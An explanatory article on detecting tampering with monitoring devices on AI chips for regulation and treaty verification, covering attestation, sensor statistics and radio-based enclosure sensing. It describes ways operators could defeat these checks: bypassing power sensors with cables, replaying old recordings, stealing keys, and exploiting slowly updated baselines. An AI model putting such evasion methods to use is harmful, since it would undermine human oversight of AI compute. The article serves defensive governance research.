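# Detecting tampering with AI compute hardware from sensor data and video

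## Monitoring devices on AI chips and what tampering with them means

A monitoring device on an AI chip is hardware in or near the chip that records or limits what the chip does or where it operates. AI chips are processors specialised for training or running AI models; the best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Several proposals for AI regulation and international AI treaties rely on such devices, but the operator, meaning the company or state that runs the data centre, has physical access to them and may want them to fail. Tamper detection means noticing that someone has disabled or altered a device, or fed it false inputs.

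The proposals focus on chips because they are hard to hide and hard to copy, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can duplicate and send around the world. A few companies also make nearly all advanced chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave most other computing alone. The verifier is the party that relies on the monitoring device, and may be a regulator, a treaty body, a rival state or the chip's manufacturer.

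### What the devices would do

The simplest job of a monitoring device is to count the floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 of these operations, but the developer supplies the figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical check on such figures.

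A meter on each chip could record the chip's activity. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the meter counts clock cycles or some other indicator of activity, and the chip signs the count with a private cryptographic key that should never leave it. The verifier receives the matching public key before measurement begins and uses it to confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody changed it on the way.

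Attestation works the same way, with a device signing a statement about its identity and the software it runs. NVIDIA's H100 GPU already has the parts for this, including keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip and a start-up check on the signature of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. But a valid signature proves only that the sender had the key. If an operator extracts the key and loads it onto another machine, or feeds a false count to the meter, the signature is still valid. How far it can be trusted therefore depends on how well the key and the meter are physically protected.

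A verifier may also want to recognise large training runs, because a rule might forbid training a new model while allowing the operator to serve a finished one to users. Signs of training include the number of chips in use, steady high throughput and the pattern of traffic between chips. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using records from a computing cluster at MIT, but notes that nobody had systematically tested them against disguised workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the idea to a recent data-centre GPU, the NVIDIA H200, using measurements from electrical current sensors. The recordings include training episodes hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving.

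The third thing to confirm is a chip's location, mainly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. A chip can respond to cryptographic challenges from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server.

Designs for international agreements combine several such measures. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras, four included on-chip verification mechanisms, and four included off-chip ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines tamper-proof cameras with measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and requires the parties to switch hardware off where the available methods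 give too little assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of measures to suffice, with complete shutdown as the last resort. Short of shutdown, this approach depends on cameras and sensors that the operator cannot defeat without being detected.

In his 2022 post "AI Governance Needs Technical Work", Mauricio Baker suggested that "software (maybe ML [machine learning]) for analyzing hardware devices or perhaps video data" could help detect efforts to tamper with hardware, but he offered no design or data. The post lists jobs for engineers, including work on counters on chips and devices on network switches that would spot unusually large training runs. Baker wanted the devices to be tamper-proof, but acknowledged in a footnote that making them literally tamper-proof might be infeasible. He thought it might be enough for the hardware to destroy itself under attack or be too expensive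 to tamper with at scale.

Three years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) developed the wider scheme into six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One layer uses security features inside the chip, two use separate devices (taps on the network between chips, and analogue sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They expected operators to be able to circumvent the hardware layers until research made substantial progress, and they listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still had to design and manufacture, or at least find.

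### Proof, evidence and response

People use "tamper-proof" loosely, but what a detector has to do depends on the kind of protection a device has. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if it stops only some of those attackers. A tamper-evident device is designed to let an inspector see afterwards, quickly and cheaply, that someone has interfered with it, but it does not prevent the interference. A tamper-responsive device (they call it "tamper-respondent") detects interference and acts on it, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the secure enclosure, the physical barrier around the chip, server or rack.

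The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes chips that check their own compliance with rules that several states have agreed on. It calls for there to be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", including highly sophisticated physical tampering.

Besides deleting keys, a tamper-responsive chip might blow its own fuses or ignite a thin layer of reactive particles on its surface. These responses do harm when the alarm is false, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts per chip could interrupt training in a cluster of thousands. The sensors also need electricity, so an attacker may wait until the chip has no power.

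A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a device's data against tampering that happens while the power is off. A PUF is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations give it a fingerprint that is hard to copy. In PUFs used for this purpose, the fingerprint belongs to the device's enclosure. When the device starts up, it measures the enclosure and uses the result to derive a cryptographic key that unlocks the data inside. If someone drilled through the enclosure while the power was off, the measurement changes, the device cannot derive the correct key and the data stay encrypted. PUFs that derive a fingerprint from memory cells on a chip do not protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

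Tamper evidence is a more modest aim than any of this. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it a promising and relatively feasible next step for AI chips, and thought it could provide enough security in some cases (CNAS, 2024). The reasoning is that it can deter tampering. An operator who defeats a device gains some unmonitored computing but risks a penalty, so tampering isn't worthwhile if the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the gain. The device doesn't have to withstand the attack, but the attack must leave lasting traces, an inspector must have the right to look for them, and someone must be willing to impose the penalty.

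The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Ansari argues that chips need the same standard, meaning that a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that others can find later. Baker and colleagues point out that if an operator refuses to cooperate, for example by denying access, verifiers could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

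The value of tamper evidence depends on how soon an inspector finds it and whether the tamperer minds being caught. Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, so an inspector who comes every few weeks could interrupt a prohibited training run, while one who comes once a year may find the broken seal only after the model is finished. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a classification of attackers based partly on their attitude to discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery; in a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden; in an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and are indifferent to discovery. Tamper evidence deters attackers in the first two settings, but in the third, only a response that takes the chip out of use makes much difference.

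### What tamperers attack, and who they are

The monitoring device itself is the obvious target. A tamperer may replace its firmware, reset its counter or extract its private key. Ansari rates the performance counters already on AI chips as the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

An attack on the sensors leaves the device intact but corrupts its input. For example, an attacker could use a cable to carry part of the current around a power sensor, or hold a photograph in front of a camera. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker may also take a system apart at the connections between its components and reassemble it differently, without breaching a chip. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres. An attacker can also block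 the device's reports, sign false ones with a stolen key, or replay an old, genuine recording as if it were current.

Tamper detection will not find an operator who disguises the work itself, for example by adding pointless computation to confuse a classifier or by spreading a training run over several data centres. These methods can mislead the verifier even when every sensor reads correctly.

Attackers differ in skill and in how much they fear discovery. A smuggler wants chips to work in a country where export rules prohibit them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri (CNAS, December 2024), describes the use of shell companies to evade such rules. Once a smuggled chip has disappeared, no inspector will examine its seal, so tamper evidence is of little use unless the chip also stops working or its failure to report reveals that it is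 missing.

A company that wants to avoid reporting rules or licence fees is easier to deter because it has a legal address and something to lose. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, by modifying firmware or exploiting flaws in the licence check, and thinks current techniques can in principle counter these attacks. Well-funded groups in permissive jurisdictions could go further with commercially available equipment, for example by inferring a key from tiny variations in a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage as it verifies a licence.

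States can do all of this, and their laboratories can also strip a chip's packaging, place probes on its internal wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, an instrument that removes or deposits material at microscopic scale.

Such laboratory work is slow, and O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier training cluster at more than 100,000 H100s. A single laboratory that needed one day per chip would take 27 years to get through 10,000 of them. Ansari therefore considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Each altered chip also gives inspectors another chance to find traces of tampering.

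This protection has gaps. A firmware flaw may take months to find but then take almost no effort to exploit on the next chip. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging spreads through a whole production run, leaving no untouched chip for comparison.

An operator can sometimes evade a rule by tampering with only a few devices. Suppose a rule caps the number of chips that may exchange data at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe an operator who splits one training run between supposedly separate clusters, each training a copy of the model on different data. The clusters can keep the copies synchronized by sharing their averaged gradients, the adjustments that each round of training makes to the model. A small number of compromised devices could carry those gradients between clusters,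 and the other chips would not need to be altered.

### The evidence available, and what remains untested on AI chips

Software can look for tampering in four kinds of evidence. The first is measurements of an enclosure, whose electrical properties and response to radio waves change when someone cuts or opens it. The second is new images and measurements of circuit boards and seals, which software compares with a record made before the hardware went into service. The third is telemetry, the operating data that a chip or server reports about itself, such as temperature, power draw and errors. False telemetry may contradict other readings. The fourth is video, which, unlike the others, can show the act and the person as well as the result. The IAEA already uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections.

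No single kind of monitoring covers every target of tampering. Checking that an enclosure is intact will not detect a cable that bypasses a sensor outside the enclosure, and a camera in the server hall will not record a firmware change made over the network.

Most of the experience with these methods comes from other hardware. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice, and listed the security of existing tamper-evident and tamper-responsive approaches as an open question. Many attestation schemes rely on trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor. The paper reported that independent testers had found numerous potential vulnerabilities in these environments on ordinary processors, and that too few had examined the versions on AI chips to establish how secure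 they were. Enclosures also pose a mechanical problem, because an AI chip needs heavy cooling and fast data links, which must both pass through the wall meant to keep intruders out.

O'Gara and colleagues similarly concluded that many anti-tamper techniques exist but that nobody had tested them extensively on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which draw little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and packs several pieces of silicon into one module. Components such as meters and secure memory are in everyday use, but their designers were not guarding against an owner determined to defeat them. The current measurements on the H200 test whether a sensor can identify a workload, not whether a verifier would notice interference with the sensor. Proper tests may need help from the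 companies that design the chips. If that help is unavailable, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a researcher can reconfigure, as a substitute.

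## How a measurement becomes an alarm

Software that looks for tampering usually works in four steps. It records measurements of untouched hardware as a baseline, extracts the informative features from each measurement, calculates a score for how far a new measurement lies from the baseline, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) applied these steps to an ordinary server with two antennas inside its case. For the baseline, the researchers measured how well radio signals at 500 frequencies travelled between the antennas. They then took 300 more measurements while varying the server's computing load, and dropped the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. For each remaining frequency, they calculated the difference from the baseline on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and averaged these differences to get the score.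 This preparation required no data from an attack, so a manufacturer could set up each server without tampering with it first.

A detector's detection rate is the share of real tampering events that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of checks on untouched hardware that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off for a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind that manages a drone's sensors and motors. The researchers recorded its power consumption with its original firmware and again with altered firmware. When they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of the recordings with original firmware, their model detected 93.2% of those with altered firmware. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 97.1%.

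### Readings that are odd only in combination

A separate threshold for each sensor can miss tampering that disrupts the relation between sensors. Suppose an AI chip draws 600 watts on average with a standard deviation of 20 watts, and runs at 60 °C on average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Power and temperature rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading of 640 watts and 64 °C is two standard deviations high on both sensors, which is normal for a busy chip. A reading of 640 watts and 56 °C is just as far from average on each sensor, but a chip that draws more power should not get cooler. Someone may have forged the temperature reading or moved the sensor.

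The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of new readings, μ the list of baseline averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each sensor and the degree to which each pair varies together. For two sensors, with readings z₁ and z₂ expressed in standard deviations from the average and a correlation of r, the formula reduces to

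d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

The hot, busy chip scores (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2. The cool, busy chip scores (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80. Without the correlation, both would score 8. If normal readings follow a bell curve, about 12% of them score above 4.2, so the first reading is unremarkable. A threshold of 27.6 would produce one false alarm per million checks, and the second reading is far above it. Real sensors produce extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, so engineers have to set the threshold from recorded data.

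A covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate when there are many features. In *SFPF*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect replaced parts in ten wireless devices from the polarization of their radio signals. Their neural network condensed each measurement into 128 features, for which a full covariance matrix has 8,256 separate entries. They kept only the 128 variances on the diagonal, so their score ignores correlations between features. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from untouched devices. The false alarm rate was between 0.33% and 3.33%, depending on signal quality. With a good signal, the detector caught every altered device in the easiest of seven replacement scenarios but missed a third of them in the hardest.

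### Small changes that last

Some tampering shifts a reading by less than its ordinary fluctuation but keeps it shifted. A cable that carries a small part of the current around a power sensor would do this. No single reading is unusual enough to raise an alarm, but many slightly unusual readings in the same direction are. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest reading's deviation from the baseline in standard deviations, and the sum S starts at zero. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero while readings are normal. The statistics program JMP sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect. The software raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. To detect a fall rather than a rise, as with the bypass cable, the software reverses the sign of z.

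With k = 0.5, successive readings of 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9 bring the sum to 0.7, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.0. These readings average one standard deviation above the baseline, so the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per reading. At that rate, with h = 5, the alarm comes after ten or eleven readings.

A limit of 5 is common on factory production lines, but it is far too low for a large fleet of chips. By a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed readings, it gives a false alarm about once in 940 readings, or every 39 days for a device that reports hourly. Raising the limit to 12 reduces this to about once in a million readings, but a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 24 readings, or one day, to detect. That delay is acceptable if the concern is a training run that lasts months.

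Successive readings from a server are rarely independent, though. A week of heavy work keeps the temperature above average throughout, and the sum climbs as if someone had tampered with the sensor. The remedy is to predict each reading from the workload and add up only the differences between the predictions and the readings.

### Learning from normal data or from known attacks

Machine learning can replace these formulas with a learned score, but there is little tampering data to learn from. Monitoring devices for AI chips are mostly still proposals, so hardly anyone has had the chance to attack one. Operators who succeeded would not publish the recordings. Researchers can stage attacks, but doing so may destroy expensive hardware and covers only the methods they think of. Thummala and colleagues describe the range of possible tampering as unknown and potentially unbounded. However, a verifier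 can collect as many recordings of untouched devices as it likes.

One-class models exploit this imbalance by training only on normal data and treating any departure from it as suspicious. An autoencoder, for instance, is a neural network that compresses a measurement into a few numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. After training on normal measurements, it reconstructs similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. *Software Unclonable Functions for IoT Devices Identification and Security* (2025) describes research in which one was trained on a processor's performance counters, with promising results on systems whose software runs on a predictable schedule.

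Thummala and colleagues trained two competing networks. A generator produced artificial power recordings, and a discriminator tried to distinguish them from real recordings of the untouched microcontroller. After training, the researchers discarded the generator and used the discriminator's output as the score.

At a 1% false alarm rate, their one-class model flagged every recording from firmware with a hidden malicious routine and 99.8% of those from firmware with an added delay. It flagged only 53% when the firmware flipped a single bit of the chip's encrypted output. It never detected a secret command that would reveal stored data, because the chip didn't execute that command during the test. A one-class model can detect an attack that nobody has seen before, but only if the attack changes something that the sensors measure. It also raises alarms for harmless changes, such as a new type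 of fan.

The alternative is a supervised classifier, which trains on labelled examples of both normal operation and known attacks. It can detect small differences that a one-class model would treat as noise, and can identify the kind of attack. But it may classify a new method of tampering as normal, because it has learned only the differences between its training examples. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same division in network intrusion detection software. Systems that use lists of known attack patterns miss new attacks, while systems that flag unusual behaviour can gradually learn to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal.

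Supervised learning works best where examples are easy to produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a classifier that distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using readings that GPUs already report once a second. The result comes from AI hardware, and anyone with a GPU can produce more examples by running more jobs. But the classifier identifies workloads rather than tampering, and according to the paper, its result holds only if nobody has falsified the readings. A verifier could use such a classifier to identify the workload and a one-class model to check the sensors that supply the classifier's readings.

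### Drift and the age of the baseline

Normal measurements change even if nobody interferes. Fans wear out, dust collects, technicians replace parts, and a new workload heats a chip differently. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, treat each radio measurement as the sum of four parts:

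measurement = baseline + drift + effect of tampering + noise

The sensor records the combined effect of noise, drift and tampering. Averaging several measurements reduces the noise but does not separate drift from tampering. When Staat and colleagues tested their server for ten days, its score rose and fell with the computing load, on a cycle of about three hours. Dropping the least stable frequencies helped, because the load and the simulated attacks mostly affected different parts of the spectrum. They cautioned that a device set up at the factory would also experience the temperatures, humidity and shocks of shipping, which their test did not include.

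As normal readings drift away from a fixed baseline, the verifier must either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more tampering. An updated baseline avoids this by following the readings, but it also follows changes that should raise an alarm. Suppose the software moves the baseline each day by 5% of the gap between it and the latest reading, and raises an alarm when the gap reaches four standard deviations. If the reading rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, because of wear or gradual tampering, the gap settles at two standard deviations and the alarm never goes off. After 100 days, the reading is ten standard deviations from where it began. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have gone off after about 40 days.

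Staat and colleagues suggested updating the baseline gradually to account for ageing, but left open how an attacker might exploit this. One compromise is to keep both the original and the updated baseline, using the updated one to catch sudden changes and the original, with a higher threshold, to limit total drift.

Repairs and upgrades require an entirely new baseline. Huang and colleagues require a new recording after every authorised hardware change, and Thummala and colleagues note that new firmware or clock settings may alter a chip's power consumption enough to require retraining. Data centres routinely make such changes, and each time the verifier needs assurance that the hardware was intact when the new recording began.

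### Testing on other devices and later dates

A detector can get good laboratory results by responding to something other than tampering. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. They found at least some data snooping, which is training or tuning a model with information it would not have in practice, in 73% of the papers. They also tested two detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. When both kinds came from Google's store, the detectors found 12% and 17% fewer of the malicious apps. One had been using the address of Google's store as a sign that an app was safe.

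A model can score well in a test without detecting tampering. Each chip has small manufacturing differences, so if recordings from one chip appear in both the training and the test data, the model can succeed by recognising the chip. If researchers record the untouched hardware in the morning and the altered hardware in the afternoon, it can succeed by detecting that the room is warmer. A fair test therefore uses devices that are not in the training data, recorded at a later date. Some methods, including the radio method of Staat and colleagues, need a separate baseline for every device. In that case, the baseline for a test device should be recorded on an earlier date than the test, and the threshold and features should be chosen using data from other devices.

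Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that all their recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, and one of their results suggests why this matters. They say the model did no better than chance on the secret command that never ran, but they list its area under the curve as zero, when chance would give 0.5. Unless the zero is a placeholder, every recording from the altered chip scored as more normal than every recording from the untouched one. A command that never ran can't explain this difference, but a change in conditions between the two sets of recordings could.

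A threshold's false alarm rate also needs to be measured on data that wasn't used to set it. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set their threshold at the largest score they had observed without tampering, which guarantees zero false alarms on those measurements but not on later ones. If a threshold equals the highest of 1,000 scores from untouched hardware, the next score still has about a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, even if the measurements don't drift. For 100,000 devices checked hourly, that means about 2,400 false alarms a day.

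### Why most alarms are false

Now suppose a much better detector raises one false alarm per million checks. A fleet of 100,000 devices, about one for every chip in a large training cluster, undergoes 876 million hourly checks a year and produces about 876 false alarms. If someone tampers with 10 of the devices and the detector catches 9, the verifier receives 885 alarms, of which about 1% are real. If each alarm caused a chip to erase its keys, the system would disable almost 1% of the untouched chips every year.

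The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software detected every trace, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Changing the detection rate made little difference, and he concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful such systems can be.

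The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

A rate of one false alarm per million checks is also far lower than any the hardware experiments above have demonstrated. At the 1% rate in Thummala and colleagues' test, hourly checks of the same fleet would produce 8.8 million false alarms a year. They designed their method to screen chips before installation, and a 1% rate is more tolerable for occasional checks. Checking each device once a year would produce about 1,000 false alarms, roughly as many as hourly checks would at a rate of one in a million. However, tampering could then go unnoticed for months.

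A second sensor of a different kind helps much more than a small improvement to the first. Suppose the second sensor detects 90% of tampering, has a 1% false alarm rate, and checks only devices the first sensor has flagged. On average, it confirms 8.1 of the 9 real alarms and 8.8 of the 876 false ones, so about 48% of confirmed alarms are real. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the odds of tampering before the new evidence by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here that ratio is 90, so odds of 9 to 876 become 810 to 876. However, the combined system catches 81% of tampered devices instead of 90%.

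Since nobody knows in advance how much tampering there will be, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results for a range of base rates. For the fleet of 100,000 devices they are:

| Devices tampered with | Real alarms, first sensor only | Real alarms, after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 48% |
| 100 | 9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 99% |

An operator who needs thousands of unmonitored chips for a training run is therefore much easier to identify than one who alters a handful.

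Whether 48% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. Axelsson cites studies of people who supervise power stations and factories, which suggest that most would have lost faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. An inspector can tolerate false alarms more easily, because there are only about 17 devices to check each year and a wasted visit does little harm compared with a missed violation. The verifier can also wait for a second alarm from the same device before acting, since random noise seldom repeats, whereas damage such as a severed wire persists. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting policies for computer networks, where acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. But waiting does not filter out false alarms caused by drift, because drift also persists.

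The calculation for the second sensor assumes that its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's. But a heatwave or a power supply fault may disturb both. If half of the 876 false alarms had causes that also always triggered the second sensor, the second sensor would confirm about 442 false alarms instead of 9, and fewer than 2% of the confirmed alarms would be real. Before relying on a pair of sensors, a verifier should count how often both raise an alarm on the same untouched device.

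## Radio waves and conductive meshes that detect a breached enclosure

A tamperer usually has to open, drill or cut an enclosure to reach a monitoring device inside a server. A conductive mesh, a fine pattern of wires in the enclosure's wall, can sense the cut. Radio antennas inside a metal case can sense objects that enter or move within it. Card readers, cash machines and hardware security modules (computers that guard encryption keys) often contain meshes, while radio sensing of a whole computer is more recent. The experiments in this section used ordinary servers, a storage container and test circuit boards rather than AI hardware.

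### What the antennas measure

A radio signal inside a closed metal case bounces off the walls, circuit boards and cables, so the receiving antenna picks up many copies that travelled different distances. These copies reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel out at others. A plot of signal strength against frequency, called the channel response, therefore depends on where everything in the case is. The Horst Görtz Institute's *When the hardware traps criminals* describes a demonstration in which researchers visibly changed the plot by slightly loosening one screw on the outside of a computer case.

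According to Staat and colleagues, it is infeasible to calculate the exact radio response of a case from its contents, or the contents from the response. A tamperer therefore can't work out which extra piece of metal would cancel a probe's effect on the response.

The 500 frequencies that their Anti-Tamper Radio measures lie between 2 and 9 GHz. One sweep takes a quarter of a second, and the system averages ten sweeps to reduce noise. The formula for the difference from the baseline at each frequency simplifies to

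d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

where a is the baseline strength and b the new one. If the signal at one frequency weakens by 10%, d is about 0.006. If it halves, d is 0.2. The formula depends on relative strength, so a faint frequency counts as much as a strong one. If the average of d exceeds the threshold, the monitor tells the computer to erase its secrets. The monitor needs a battery so that it keeps working when someone cuts the power.

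### Needles in an empty box and a running server

Staat and colleagues tested the system with a robot that lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid of a case. The needles stood in for the thin probes a tamperer would use to read signals from a circuit board.

They began with an empty aluminium box, 60 cm long and 11 cm high. A needle 0.3 mm thick had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 mm inside, after which the score rose roughly in proportion to the depth. The score also rose in proportion to the needle's thickness. The system reliably detected the thinnest needles tested, 0.1 mm thick, from a depth of 16 mm. However, the researchers compared thicknesses using 21 holes along the line between the antennas, where such a sensor tends to be most sensitive.

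An empty box also makes detection unusually easy. Its bare walls keep reflecting the signal, and each reflection gives the signal another chance to hit the needle. The needle's effect was smaller when the researchers put in either a computer mainboard or a mat that absorbs radio waves. With the mat in place, they could still detect a 0.3 mm needle at every position. The real server they tested next absorbed signals about as strongly as the mat did.

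The test server was a Dell PowerEdge 2850, an ordinary 19-inch server with two processors. The researchers drilled 636 holes in its lid, but the parts underneath left room for a needle at only 170. In a first test with the fans off, a needle 1 mm thick and 40 mm deep had a clear effect in one region of the case and little in another, where components shielded it from the antennas. The later tests covered 117 holes in the sensitive region, so their detection rates leave out almost a third of the holes that could admit a needle.

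For ten days, the robot inserted 1 mm needles to a depth of 40 mm while the processors alternated between idle and full load. With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, the system using a professional laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, with slight variation over the ten days. A version built from mass-produced radio chips, which cost less than $5, detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes.

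The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the threshold from the same measurements. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days would be a short test. A monitor that averages ten sweeps could make about 35,000 checks a day, and ten days without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below one in 100,000 checks.

Fans and heat caused much of the disturbance. The score jumped when the researchers connected the power, which started the fans in the power supply, and again when they booted the server and the main fans came on. The score also rose and fell with computing load, while the processors' temperature swung by more than 20 °C. A monitor could keep a separate baseline for each state of the machine, but it would then need a trustworthy report of the machine's current state.

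The position of the antennas matters as much as the threshold. Components shield some areas from the sensor, but more antennas can cover these. The sensor also responds poorly within about a quarter of a wavelength of the metal walls, which is roughly 0.8 to 3.5 cm at these frequencies. The server's mainboard lies close to the floor of the case, so someone who drilled from below could probably reach it without leaving this blind zone. Staat and colleagues thought that only a redesign of the system would solve this.

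Detecting a thin needle is in some ways harder than AI governance requires. An operator who wants to carry current around a power sensor has to bring in a cable, and one who wants to replace a monitoring device has to open the lid, which affects the signal much more than a needle does. But the test was too easy in one respect, because every needle was metal. Staat and colleagues suggest that a plastic needle carrying a wire thinner than 0.05 mm would expose less material to the radio waves, but they left this for later work. The holes for the needles were made before the test. A real tamperer might have to drill them in a running machine, which the researchers believe would itself disturb the signal.

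They presented the work as a study of what radio can detect, not as a finished product. Their measuring equipment stood outside the case, for instance, but a working system has to sit inside and protect itself. According to CASA's *When the hardware traps criminals*, a version of the same article from the research cluster behind the project, an IT company already protects components of critical infrastructure this way.

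### Changing the reflections on purpose

Anti-Tamper Radio checks for the same response every time, so a tamperer who learned that response could transmit a matching signal to the receiver while working inside the case. The system also sweeps across 7 GHz of spectrum, which makes it harder to comply with radio regulations, and the fans disturb its measurements. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tried to reduce all of these problems by adding a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of many small elements that can each switch electronically between different ways of reflecting a radio wave. Switching some of them changes the signal's paths through the case, and therefore the response.

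The original system gets a detailed fingerprint by measuring one arrangement of reflections at many frequencies. With the panel, the system can instead measure many arrangements within a narrow band of frequencies. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues reduced the bandwidth to as little as 20 MHz, which is about the width of one Wi-Fi channel and 1/350 of the original bandwidth.

The monitor can also pick arrangements from a secret list, so that a tamperer doesn't know which response to imitate. A panel of 64 elements with two states each, for example, has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible arrangements. The panel made detection more robust when fans were moving, although the system still missed some tampering.

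Researchers had already applied the same idea to a whole room. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023) describes how to remotely monitor valuable items on an adversary's premises by measuring how a room and its contents scatter and absorb radio waves. The main example is nuclear disarmament, where one country wants to know that nobody has moved the warheads in another country's store. According to CASA's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, the researchers tested the method in a container with two antennas and 20 adjustable mirrors, and it detected the movement of a barrel.

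The mirrors prevent the host country from resending an old radio map, according to Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE). The inspectors first need access to the room, where they set the mirrors in many combinations of positions, record the response to each and keep the records secret. After they leave, they send the host one of these combinations. The host sets the mirrors accordingly, measures the response and returns it. If it matches the inspectors' record, the room is as they left it. The inspectors use each combination only once, so the host can't reuse an earlier answer.

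The principle comes from Rührmair (2014), in *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, who asked how one party could prove a physical fact, such as an object's temperature or destruction, to another over a digital link. His protocols work without secret keys or trusted measuring equipment at the site, whereas Anti-Tamper Radio needs trusted equipment because a tamperer who controls the monitor can suppress its alarm.

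The method works only if the host can't predict the answers, and a huge number of combinations doesn't guarantee that. If each of the 20 mirrors has ten positions, there are 10^20 combinations. But if each mirror added its own contribution to the signal independently, the host could measure 181 combinations (one starting point and nine alternatives for each mirror) and calculate the rest. Prediction is harder because waves also travel between mirrors, so each mirror's effect depends on the positions of the others. If the mirrors interacted only in pairs, the host would need about 15,600 measurements, and interactions among larger groups would require many more. The inspectors can also demand an answer before the host has time for a long calculation.

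A warhead store suits this method because nothing in it should move for months. In a working data hall, technicians regularly come in to replace parts, and each visit would change the response. The method would fit better where chips are supposed to stay idle, for example if a treaty required a state to switch them off and keep them in a locked room.
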